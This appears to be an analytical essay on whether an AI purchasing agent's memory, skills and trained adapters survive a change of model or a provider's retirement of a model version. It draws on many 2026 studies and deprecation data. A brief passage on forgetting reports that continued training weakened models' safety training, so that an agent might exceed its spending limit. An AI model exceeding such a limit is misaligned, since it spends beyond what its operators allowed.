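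In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's longer notes kept 64.5 percent. Asking a model to rewrite the inherited notes in its own style did not help, although in one direction the model rewrote fewer than half of the notes it was meant to. The readers in this experiment mostly failed because the notes left out the fact, not because they couldn't interpret a line such as "usual check on pallets". If that is typical, poor record-keeping is a bigger problem for agents' notes than anything like tacit knowledge, and a firm can fix it while the incumbent is still at work.

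### The value of the raw history

Goyal and Ray also measured the *cost to recover*, meaning the cost of the cheapest repair that brings the new model to a chosen share of the performance it would have had with memory it built itself. The results below use a target of 90 percent.

| Repair | Qwen takes over from Llama | Llama takes over from Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes using only the notes | 0 of 48 histories | 0 of 48 |
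| Rebuild the notes from the raw history | 34 of 48, typically for $0.76 | 0 of 48 |
| Re-embed the chunks | 48 of 48, for about a cent | 48 of 48, for about a cent |
| Rebuild the records in the shared form | 48 of 48, for almost nothing | 48 of 48, for almost nothing |

Llama failed to rebuild any notes because every attempt hit the output limit, so it might have succeeded with a higher one. Llama had also done better with Qwen's untouched notes than with its own, so the distributor would apparently have done best to leave those notes alone. Averaged across both directions, repair from the raw history scored 8.9 points higher than repair from the notes, above the five-point threshold.

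A new model cannot recover a fact that was not kept. *MIGRO* (2026), a paper describing a memory system, proves that if two different histories lead to the same notes, no model relying on those notes can reliably answer a question whose answer differs between the histories, however capable it is. Suppose the finance director raised the agent's spending limit from $500 to $5,000, and the agent replaced the old figure in its notes. A new model could not tell from the notes whether a $2,000 order placed last spring had exceeded the limit at the time. To avoid this, *MIGRO*'s memory system keeps every record exactly and selects what the model reads only when someone asks a question.

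Storage is a minor obstacle. *MIGRO* stores histories of a million tokens, or several thick books, in less than 2 megabytes each, not counting software that many histories can share. The problems with keeping everything are mainly legal and practical, because the history contains prices, names and perhaps things that people expected the firm to delete. Goyal and Ray recommend an encrypted copy that few people can open, with a schedule for deleting it.

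Changing the embedder can also make an agent forget things. When Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedder to its next version and rebuilt the whole search index, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 54.5 percent. When they converted only half of the index, accuracy reached 47.5 percent. Both versions produced lists of 1,024 numbers, so the software kept running and reported no error, but the lists from one version were not comparable with those from the other. Search indexes were among the easiest things to move in this test because the text behind them still existed, although the 6sense product chief had named them among the hardest.

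### Lessons learned from feedback

The purchasing agent's notes also contain lessons about how to do the job. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, studied such lessons using a test of 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, searches about 700 policy documents and changes the customer's records. It succeeds if the final records match the correct ones. The agents attempted every task four times and could write a "when this happens, do that" rule to memory after each attempt.

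Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.3 percent when it was told only whether each attempt had passed or failed, and to 17 percent when it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Corrections also helped the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, whose success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 percent.

Tablan and colleagues then froze the memory that each model had built from corrections and gave it to the other model. Mistral rose from 6.4 to 28.9 percent with Sonnet's memory, and Sonnet rose from 24.8 to 31.4 percent with Mistral's. Mistral gained more mostly because Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral had solved only 7 that Sonnet never solved alone. With the other model's memory, each model succeeded in roughly 31 percent of its attempts at those tasks, though seven tasks are too few for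 a precise estimate.

These results may be too favourable. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company and tested its product, Spark. The feedback was always correct, because the test included the right answer to every task. They ran each condition only once, and they tested the exchanged memories on the same 97 tasks the models had used to build them. They point out that the customers' wording varied between attempts and that a different model could apply the rules, so the memory was more than a list of answers. But they acknowledge that the experiment does not measure how well the rules work on new kinds of task. The distributor's feedback would also be much worse, because nobody tells a purchasing agent which supplier it should have chosen, and an overpriced order may never be noticed.

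The experiment also shows that a memory may do little to protect a weak incumbent. On its fourth attempt, with nearly all of its corrections in memory, Mistral solved 23 of the 97 tasks, or 24 percent. Sonnet solved about as many with no memory, and more with Mistral's. At least on this test, an agent's accumulated experience helped about as much as one large step in model quality, so memory would entrench an agent mainly against rivals of similar ability.

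### When another model's memory does harm

Some models do worse with another model's memory than with none. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, gave models summaries of how another model had solved mathematics and programming problems. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 52.2 percent on one mathematics test without memory and 50.6 percent with the memory of a Qwen model more than four times its size. Its score on one programming test fell from 42.7 to 34.1 percent, but it improved slightly on the other two tests. A small Llama model averaged 41.7 percent without memory, 45.6 percent with its own memory, and 36.3 percent with the large Qwen model's.

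Chang and colleagues think that such memories mix knowledge of the task with the writer's habits. Their remedy is to have several models attempt the same problem, compare a good attempt with a bad one, and record only the rule that separates them. With this memory, the small Qwen model averaged 71.6 percent across the four tests, up from 57.1 percent without memory. It reached 67.5 percent when it compared only its own attempts, so much of its gain came from the comparison rather than from the second model. The Llama model averaged 53.9 percent when another model took part and 45 percent when it compared only its own attempts, which was about the same as with its own ordinary memory.

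Memory written by another model helped coding agents slightly. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of a model that wrote the memory and a model that read it. Another model's memory raised average success by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, while the reader's own memory raised it by 1.1 to 2.8 points. The memories came from different kinds of programming work than the test tasks, and most of what helped was general advice, such as checking a change with a quick test before submitting it.

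Short, general lessons helped more than detailed logs. In one case, an agent followed the commands in an old log so closely that it ran into an error. The raw history is still worth keeping as a source for rebuilding notes.

Written procedures, which developers call skills, can work better for one model than for another. *SkillRevise* (2026) tested four other models with skills that GPT-5.5 had written, on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had already solved. It compared the results with those from skills revised for each model.

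| Model using the skills | Solved with no skills | With GPT-5.5's skills | With skills revised for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

Opus got about two-thirds of the possible benefit from GPT-5.5's unrevised skills, but Kimi got less than a fifth. A firm that judged Kimi on its first day with another model's skills would badly underestimate it. *WikiSkill* (2026) found that general procedures transfer well between models, but workarounds for one model's weaknesses can make another model worse. The instruction to round order quantities down is such a workaround, because it was written for a model that rounded up.

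### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about what the memory contains. A delivery date is true whichever model reads it, but a method for solving equations helps only a model that can carry it out. Memory that consists mainly of facts has transferred well between models. *MIGRO* passed memory from one model to others of different makes and tested them on 1,986 questions about long conversations. Phi scored 49.73 with the inherited memory and 49.65 with memory it built itself, and a small Mistral model scored 45.48 and 45.19.

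*MIGRO* evaluates its own system with a scoring formula chosen after the runs, so its results for a rival system, Mem0, are more persuasive. Mem0 uses a model to extract the important facts. A larger Qwen model scored 53.2 with the Mem0 memory it inherited from a small Qwen model, and 54.9 with one it built itself. After two more upgrades, the inherited and rebuilt memories both scored 57.2. All of these models came from one family, which probably made the transfer easier.

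The feedback used to build a memory may also affect whether it transfers. The rules in the bank experiment contained verified answers, which should be useful to any model that reads them, while the summaries in Chang and colleagues' experiment described one model's own way of working. But Tablan and colleagues exchanged only the memories built from corrections, so it is unknown whether memories built from pass-or-fail verdicts would have transferred as well. The two experiments also differ in their models and tasks.

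The effect of direction also depends on the content. A better writer leaves out fewer facts, which explains why Llama gained from Qwen's notes. But the large model's methods harmed the small models that read them, perhaps because the small models could not follow them. When the new model is stronger, as it usually is, facts that the old model failed to record are a bigger concern for an organization than methods too advanced for the new model. A stronger model may also gain little from the memory it reads. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), one model's memory raised the score of the smallest model that read it by 13.4 points on a retail customer-service test, while three larger models showed no measurable gain.

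The 13-point loss may also occur only with small models that take poor notes. *ContextFact* (2026) tested every pairing of five writer models and five reader models, including Opus 5.5, on questions about long conversations. Switching the writer changed accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, while switching the reader changed it by 6.8 to 8.1. If this holds for office work, an organization that replaces one capable model with another should lose little by reusing the old model's notes, and the quality of the new model will matter more.

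An organization can also improve its notes before it changes models. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) recommends storing neutral evidence rather than the writer's conclusions, because a later model may inherit a conclusion without the facts behind it. For example, "Late on three of the last four orders before a holiday" is a better note than "unreliable". Using experience from more than one model also helps. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills drawn from several models' work reached 73.1 percent accuracy, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 percent for skills from a single model.

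### What years of real work would add

None of these experiments used the memory of an agent that had worked in an organization for years. Goyal and Ray's histories were short enough for both models to read in full, whereas the purchasing agent's successor would have to rely on search or notes. Questions that require connecting distant events are also much harder than questions about single facts. On histories of a million tokens, *MIGRO* scored 67 at extracting information but only 40 at resolving contradictions and 37 at putting events in order.

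The test questions also have answers that a program or another model can mark. It is harder to tell whether an agent still has good judgment about when to push a supplier on price, and a firm might not notice for months that the agent had lost it. The experiments don't show how errors build up over repeated changes of model. Over ten years, the distributor might change models a dozen times, and each new model might shorten and rewrite the memory it inherited. *MIGRO* let a new model keep adding to an inherited memory, and the resulting memory scored almost the same as a full rebuild, but this test covered only one change of model, on conversations whose contents were already fixed.

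The transfer could also be easier in real work than in the tests. The readers in these experiments had nobody to ask, whereas a successor at the distributor can ask the warehouse manager about an unclear note. It can also look up old orders in the ledger and correct its mistakes as they are found.

Before switching models, the distributor can run a small version of the test by asking both models the same questions about past orders. Goyal and Ray used the score on 20 questions to predict the score on the other 140, and the prediction was typically off by about 10 points. A check of that size would catch a new model that failed on questions about half the suppliers. To detect a loss of 3 or 4 points, the distributor would need hundreds of questions and someone who still knew the answers.

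## Would agents that keep learning on the job hold knowledge no successor could take over?

Agents that learn by changing their own weights would hold some knowledge that nobody could read. A successor could probably acquire most of it by training on the old agent's decisions, but only if the old model still runs, its provider permits the training, and the organization knows which cases to ask it about. Knowledge kept in written notes is less of a problem, because a new model can usually use them.

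### Two places to keep experience

*Continual learning* means getting better over a series of tasks by using experience from earlier ones, without losing abilities that are still useful. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test of this ability, describes an agent by its weights, θ, and by whatever its harness has stored, s. After some new experience, e, an update rule U turns the old pair into a new one:

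(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

If θ′ equals θ, the agent has learned only through its *context*, which is the text a model reads while working on a task, including anything the harness retrieves. If the weights have changed, the experience can affect every later answer without taking up room in the context.

The distributor's purchasing agent learns through its context. It orders early before a public holiday because the harness retrieves a note about the supplier that delivers late. If someone trained the model on eighteen months of orders instead, the agent might order early without any note, and there would be no text explaining why.

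Research on continual learning long focused on updating a model's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift towards memories, libraries of skills and other material in the harness. For example, in *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged and gave it a growing bank of past cases, including failures. The cases raised its scores on unfamiliar kinds of tasks by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

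### What products do in late 2026

Some leading agents learn by storing text. Claude Cowork and Codex save memories and skills through workflows their developers set in advance, according to *Continual Learning Exam*, although the agents can choose what to keep.

The same paper tested 17 combinations of model and harness, all with fixed weights, on 120 professional jobs. Each job had five assignments that built on one another, and an agent had to pass one to reach the next. The best combination, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67 percent of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the jobs. These scores depend on both the ability to do the work and the ability to learn from it, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent learned little.

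Companies can also pay to have a model's weights trained on their own work. Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that Microsoft's Foundry platform can now use an organization's data to train supported models with *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns good scores. In a preview feature, experts rate and comment on records of an agent's work, and Foundry uses their ratings for later improvements. Teams can measure each change against the previous baseline. This looks more like a series of supervised training rounds than an agent that changes after every order.

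A start-up, Devotion AI Labs, wants to put the learning in a separate model. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a model that continuously learns a firm's workflows and its employees' undocumented expertise, then refines prompts before they reach a general model. If this model works as the company says, the distributor could change the general model and keep what the separate one had learned, but the distributor would then depend on Devotion.

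### How much weight training adds

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes. The researchers, from Apple and the University of California San Diego, gave 109 tasks in four environments to one model with 9 billion weights. The model had to fix 22 faults in a software project, carry out 21 file-handling tasks in a set of simulated apps, take 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and correct 44 queries to a financial database.

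The model made 16 attempts at each task before learning anything from it. Only those attempts counted towards the score, so it measures how much earlier tasks had helped. To learn through context, the model read transcripts of its earlier attempts and their results. To learn through weights, it trained an adapter by reinforcement learning, which favoured attempts that scored above their group's average.

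| How the model learned | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28.8% |
| Through weights | 37.0% |
| Through context | 49.4% |
| Through both | 51.6% |

The last two rows use the best of four ways of choosing transcripts. Across all four, weight training added 1.1 to 6.3 points to the success rate achieved with context. The 2.2-point gain in the table is uncertain because each of the two means has a standard error of at least one point. Another method of weight training, used without transcripts, lowered mean success to 27.1 percent.

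The model that learned both ways scored 22.8 points higher than the one that learned nothing. Transcripts alone were enough to gain 20.6 of those points, or about 90 percent, and an organization can copy transcripts. If the distributor's $15,000 monthly replacement gap split the same way, only about $1,450 of it would depend on trained weights.

The true share could be larger. The same model wrote and read the transcripts, so the experiment did not test a handover, and a different model might get less from them. The runs were also short compared with eighteen months of purchasing. On the database, which had the most tasks, weight training alone did about as well as context alone. In two other environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, adding weight training to context raised scores by 6.4 and 4.3 points, although the researchers ran each with only one task order.

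Some of what weight training added may be easy to put into words. When the model could read transcripts, it looked up familiar information less often, which saved time, but it also skipped useful checks. On the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running a query first. When its weights were trained as well, it went back to running queries. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they have not shown the extra checks caused the extra successes. If the checks did, a written instruction to test each query might have much the same effect, though nobody tried this in the experiment.

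An organization could still lose a lot of performance immediately after giving up an adapter. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested agents that had learned through both an adapter and transcripts, removing one part at a time. On the software project, one such agent succeeded in 43.8 percent of attempts with both parts, 32.1 percent with only the adapter and 23.6 percent with only the transcripts. This result comes from a single trained agent on tasks it had already seen, but it suggests that the 2.2-point average understates the immediate loss, because transcripts from an agent with an adapter may not be enough for a model without one. In the file-handling environment, however, the transcripts alone preserved most of the agent's performance.

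They also moved the parts to environments where the agent had not worked. Transcripts from each of the other three environments raised success on the software project but lowered it on the file-handling tasks. The adapters had mixed effects. Some experience therefore helped elsewhere, as a buyer's general skills do at a new employer, but some did harm, so a rival distributor could not count on benefiting from this distributor's trained agent.

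### Why trained knowledge might be tacit

Knowledge in weights fits the definition of tacit knowledge because an agent, like the people in Polanyi's remark, could know more than it could tell. Suppose the purchasing agent has learned from thousands of emails that a certain vagueness about delivery dates means a supplier is running short. It orders from another supplier in time, but neither its notes nor its scripts contain the rule. An adapter for even a small model can consist of 17 million numbers, and nobody could find the rule by reading them.

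The distributor would at least know to ask the agent about a puzzling script, but it might never think to ask about vague emails, because it wouldn't know that the agent had learned anything from them.

A trained model could also hold knowledge that was once written down. Long contexts cost more to process, so a provider has a reason to train a model on the model's own notes and then stop supplying them. The distributor would save money, but if it deleted the notes, the knowledge would remain only in the model, in a form people can't read.

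The distributor also could not simply move the adapter to a new model. In the common design, each affected layer of the model multiplies its input, x, by a table of weights, W. The adapter adds a small correction, so the layer computes (W + BA)x, where B and A are much smaller tables that hold the new learning. Training adjusts B and A to work with a particular W and with the inputs that the earlier layers produce, both of which change in a new model.

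Sometimes an adapter cannot be moved to a new model because the new model lacks the parts it corrects. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two generations of the Qwen model. The older one has 28 layers. The newer one has 24, and 18 of those use a different mechanism that lacks some of the tables the adapter was meant to correct. According to Apple's documentation, adapters for its on-device model are likewise tied to one version of that model, which Apple changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

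An adapter can fail even when it loads without an error. Chen and colleagues took personal adapters trained to tag films as individual users would and copied them to an updated model with the same structure. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23 percent of the answers that had been correct were now wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) also found that updated versions of a Llama model did worse with an old adapter than the original model had.

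Researchers are trying to convert adapters mathematically. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) claims to transfer them between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without data or further training. Chen and colleagues tried one published conversion method on a different pair of models and found it performed poorly.

### Teaching a successor by example

Besides converting the adapter, an organization can train a new model to imitate the old one, much as an apprentice learns skills by watching someone who can't describe them. In *distillation*, the old model answers many questions and the new model is trained to give the same answers. This doesn't depend on whether the old model can explain itself accurately.

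A model can answer far more questions than a retiring craftsman could. A departing buyer might talk through a few dozen difficult orders, but a purchasing agent could decide ten thousand while an exact copy of it keeps placing orders.

In *Trans-LoRA*, Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tested distillation as a way to move adapters between models. They assumed that only five of the original training examples were still available. The new model wrote more questions like those in the examples. A filter rejected any that did not resemble the original training questions, and the old model, with its adapter, answered the rest. The researchers then trained an adapter for the new model on those answers.

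Across 27 reasoning tasks, the old Llama model scored 43.32 percent with its adapter, while the new, larger Llama model scored 37.85 percent without an adapter. The share of this gap that the new model closed depended on what the researchers asked the old model.

| Material put to the old model | New model's score | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random Wikipedia text | 37.32% | None |
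| The five samples | 39.82% | 36% |
| Generated questions without the filter | 41.95% | 75% |
| Generated questions with the filter | 43.41% | All |

After a second handover, from the larger Llama model to a Gemma model, the score was 45.04 percent, so the learning carried over through two changes of model. However, these were public tests of general abilities. On a set of 57 academic subjects, the new Llama model scored 53.72 percent with no adapter, while the old one scored 45.89 percent with its adapter. A new model may well have more general knowledge than its predecessor, in chemistry for example, but it cannot already contain facts specific to one organization, such as which supplier delivers late.

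The film-tagging experiment is closer to that problem, because each user's tags reflected personal habits. Chen and colleagues studied 19 users, who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. When a new generation of the model used only its manufacturer's general tagging adapter, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another. The researchers then gave the old personal model up to 128 descriptions of films the user had already tagged, with the tags removed, and trained a new adapter to match that model's answers. This restored the old accuracy in all three upgrades they tested.

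The new model learned the probability that the old model gave to each of 15 tags, not just its first choice. This included how the old model weighed "dark comedy" against "violence" for an ambiguous film. When the researchers used a teacher model that had not been trained on the user's data, the results were worse, so the benefit came from what the old model had learned about that person. On a phone, one such handover took 38 minutes and used 20 percent of the battery.

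Someone's taste in films is a fairly simple kind of knowledge. A purchasing decision might depend on twenty emails, a forecast and the state of the warehouse, and an agent might take fifty steps to reach it. Neither experiment tested distillation on work of that length, but they show that knowledge can be handed over without a written rule.

### What the handover depends on

**The old model must still be available.** Once a provider retires it, an adapter has nothing to run on. Before then, the distributor can record the old model's decisions on a wide range of orders, much as Chen and colleagues saved all of their old model's answers before loading the new one. After the model is retired, the distributor can't collect any more decisions from it.

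The provider must also cooperate. If its contract bars customers from training other models on its model's outputs, the distributor cannot legally use distillation to move to a rival. The provider might also show only the agent's final choice, without the probabilities. A new model can learn from final answers, but in the phone experiments on headline writing, retraining the new model on the user's own headlines worked better than training it on the old model's text.

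A provider has good reason to help customers move to its own next model. Wang and colleagues designed their method for cloud companies that may need to move thousands of customers' adapters at once without keeping those customers' data. But a provider would have no reason to move an adapter to a competitor's model. Training an agent's weights could therefore make it easier for customers to upgrade but no easier to leave, which would strengthen the provider's bargaining position.

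The choice of questions also matters. When the phone had kept no film descriptions, Chen and colleagues used public or generated ones, which recovered much of the old performance but generally less than the user's own history did. On another task, predicting product ratings, even 128 items from the user's history were too few, and the full history worked better. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the new model sometimes misinterpreted a task and generated questions with no correct answer. Showing it 15 samples instead of five raised the score on one such task by 13 percent.

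The distributor is fairly well placed here because its ledger is full of real orders. It can give each order to the old agent, together with the emails and stock levels from the day it was placed. Ordinary orders would cover routine skills but might not reveal how the agent would respond to a product recall or a supplier's bankruptcy, so someone who understands purchasing would have to invent such cases.

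Distillation also copies faults. If the distributor is replacing the agent because it skips second quotes, a successor trained on its decisions will learn to skip them too. The distributor would first have to remove or correct those decisions, which requires someone who can recognize them. Distillation is therefore more useful when the distributor is replacing an agent because of a high fee than because of bad conduct.

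It may be simpler to keep the records the old agent learned from. In the film-tagging experiment, new models trained on the users' original tags were 2.4 and 2.3 points more accurate than the old personal models in the two Qwen upgrades. Chen and colleagues avoided this method because keeping people's choices on a phone for years raises privacy concerns. A distributor already keeps its orders for accounting. If it also had the staff's corrections and ratings and the results of the agent's attempts, it could train a successor without the old model's help, but some of these records may exist only on the provider's platform.

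### How much an agent can accumulate

Training a model on new tasks can damage what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting* that researchers have known about since 1989. Hou and colleagues report that Luo and co-authors found language models lost subject knowledge, reasoning ability and reading comprehension as they were trained on more tasks. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more.

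Forgetting limits how far an incumbent can pull ahead by updating its weights. If each year's training erases part of what the agent learned the year before, an agent with five years' experience may have much less than five times the useful knowledge of an agent with one, so a successor would have less to catch up on.

The limit depends partly on how the model is trained. Hou and colleagues report that models forget less when they train on their own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than when they train on examples collected in advance. They also cite evidence that some knowledge that seems forgotten can be recovered. The distributor could save a dated copy of the adapter after each round of training and go back to an earlier one if the agent got worse, as long as the base model had not changed.

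Forgetting can affect conduct as well as skill. In another experiment in the survey, training on a sequence of new tasks weakened models' safety training and their ability to follow instructions. A purchasing agent might become better at predicting shortages but worse at staying within its spending limit. The distributor should therefore repeat its old tests after every round of training, including those the agent has always passed.

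Learning through context has limits too. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' software project, when both failed and successful attempts were eligible, the model had room for transcripts from only about three to six of the 21 earlier tasks. A searchable store can hold far more, but Zhou and colleagues warn that if an agent keeps adding cases without selecting them, the burden of searching can outweigh the benefit.

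Forgetting also makes the old agent a less reliable teacher. If it learned how to handle a supplier's bankruptcy and later training erased the lesson, the successor can't recover it by questioning the old agent and will have to learn it from the distributor's records.

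## What happens when a provider retires a model version?

When a provider retires a model version, many customers update their software only after requests to the old version start to fail, and few switch providers. The distributor would have to replace part of its purchasing agent on a date the provider chose, even if that date fell in the week before a public holiday.

### Why an old model is not like old software

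Programmers build much of their software from *libraries*, collections of ready-made code. If a library's developers stop supporting it, a company can keep using its copy. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites research showing that Java developers largely ignore warnings that part of a library is out of date. They can usually do this because the old code keeps running.

The distributor has no copy of a hosted model, so its harness sends every request to the provider's computers. After the retirement date, the provider rejects those requests. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request to one of the company's retired models gets a "not found" error. The distributor might also depend on a retiring model through another company's product without knowing it. The automation platform Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow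 using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that day.

TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google chose 1 December 2026 to start sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models instead of rejecting them. Customers' software keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost change. For a purchasing agent, this could be worse than an error, because an error stops the orders and somebody notices, whereas a new model that misreads "three weeks' stock" would keep buying.

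### How much notice customers get

| Provider | Kind of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialized variants, such as versions for coding | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days |
| Google | Generally available | None stated, but Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date |
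| Google | Previews | 2 weeks |

The Google rows come from Kim, and the others from the providers' own pages. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. It also says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

These promises can change. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offered six months' notice and guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year. OpenAI gave three months' notice rather than six when it announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions on 14 January 2027. Either OpenAI does not count these models as generally available or it broke its own rule. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

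Kim cites trackers that put the typical life of a model at 6 to 12 months, compared with 18 to 24 months previously. The distributor's agent has been running for eighteen months, so it has probably changed models at least once. Any experience it retains from its first months is in the notes and scripts, because the provider has retired the model it used then.

Providers also retire the tools around a model. OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder, its evaluation service and its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A distributor that kept its test cases only in the evaluation service would need to move them by then or lose its best way to judge a successor model.

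Retirement is harder on customers with *fine-tuned* models, which have had extra training for a particular use. A fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the base model it was built on. OpenAI is also closing the service customers use to fine-tune models themselves, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers cannot start new training there. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until the base model is retired, but they cannot use that service to train replacements.

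### Most migrations come late

Kim measured how developers respond to retirements by searching GitHub for *commits*, which are recorded changes to a project's code. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these to official retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two researchers then independently checked 300 of the matches, answering six questions about each. Their agreement was between 0.89 and 0.95 on five of the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged only 62 percent of the matches to be real migrations. Many of the others just updated a list of models, and Kim adjusted the estimates to account for the false matches.

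Developers made an estimated 82 percent of the migrations after the shutdown date, give or take about three points. In the unadjusted data, the median migration came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late migrations, only 9 percent came within a week of the shutdown and 55 percent within three months.

The detailed results are less alarming than Kim's summary, which describes these as applications that had already started failing. Of the late migrations that the two researchers confirmed, 40 percent were repairs to a working product, 45 percent were planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14 percent were tidying up. Forty percent of 82 is 33, so about a third of all migrations were emergency repairs. The true share of applications that broke is probably somewhat higher, because developers don't always describe a fault when they fix it.

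In about 8 percent of confirmed migrations, the software had hidden the failure, for instance by returning an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. One of the distributor's scripts could also hide a failure by treating an error as a sign that there was nothing to order.

### Whether longer notice helps

An estimated 89 percent of migrations away from Anthropic's models came late, compared with 66 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice. The pattern is much less regular across individual retirements.

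| What the provider retired | Notice in days | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 13% |

In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice lowers the odds of a late migration by about 60 percent. But the clearest evidence for this is a single case, the one-year notice for the Assistants API. That was a service for building agents rather than an AI model, and leaving it meant rewriting code, so developers may have planned ahead because the job was large. With about six months' notice, 59 to 97 percent of migrations were late, which is not consistently better than with two months. Kim's data are good evidence that a year's notice helps, but little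 evidence that six months helps more than two.

A firm shutdown date may matter too. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers moved away from it at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week, with no rush around either date. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, fixes rose to 25 times their usual weekly level. Kim cannot tell whether Google's shutdown was gradual or the projects depended less on the model.

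Projects that had already been through a retirement were no more likely to migrate on time for the next one. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through two or more retirements, and 73 percent of their migrations were late the first time, the same rate as in later retirements. They did recover faster in later retirements, typically 22 days after the shutdown instead of 45. Popular projects were late about as often as obscure ones.

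This evidence comes from public code, much of which may belong to hobbyists. A company with paying customers has stronger reasons to migrate on time, but also more to test. Kim could find only commits that named the retired model, so the study misses developers who switched without naming it and projects that never recovered.

### How much work a migration takes

| Type of application | Number of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
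|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to a model and uses the answers | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The purchasing agent uses tools and retrieves its own notes, so it would belong somewhere in the middle rows. In the migrations that the two researchers confirmed, the median for each of the three heavier types was between 224 and 411 lines. This suggests that the exact figures are unreliable, although simple applications clearly need the least work.

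Even 155 lines is a small job for a programmer, and small compared with the distributor's $80,000 switching cost. But the line count excludes the work of checking whether the new model does the job properly, which many developers may not have done. Only 4.5 percent of the commit messages in Kim's matched sample mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests.

The search company Tursio did test, and it needed far longer than the line counts suggest. Its product turns business questions in ordinary English into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio built it on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI later scheduled for shutdown with a year's notice. Tursio moved to a preview of GPT-4.5, then to GPT-4.1 after OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire the preview.

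Tursio's old prompts had passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but they passed only 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5 and 98 percent on GPT-4.1. The company's customers ran thousands of queries a day, so if the tests were typical, a 2 percent failure rate would mean dozens of wrong answers daily. The newer models sometimes misread a column called "TIMES_LATE", which counted late payments or something similar, as a date. GPT-4.1 also needed instructions for things that GPT-4-32k had done without them, such as sorting results when someone asked about a trend over time.

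Tursio rewrote its prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. This first migration took a couple of months. The company also built a set of 110 questions from its customers' past queries. With these questions and a fixed procedure, it could migrate in a couple of weeks. Tripathi and colleagues work for Tursio and report only their own experience. Still, the case shows that a firm can make each change of model faster by keeping good tests, which most of the projects on GitHub seem not to do.

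Kim cites Xu and Wu, who found in 2026 that overall scores hide individual tasks on which a newer commercial model does worse than the old one. For example, a new model might place 95 percent of orders correctly, as the old one did, but get a different 5 percent wrong. Staff who had learned which orders to double-check would then miss the new mistakes.

### The shutdown of October 2026

OpenAI carried out its largest retirement so far on 23 October 2026, about six months after giving notice. It retired versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with fine-tuned versions of several of them. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. One developer replied that many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting their fine-tuned models. Another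 threatened to move to Mistral, a Chinese model or an open-source one rather than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

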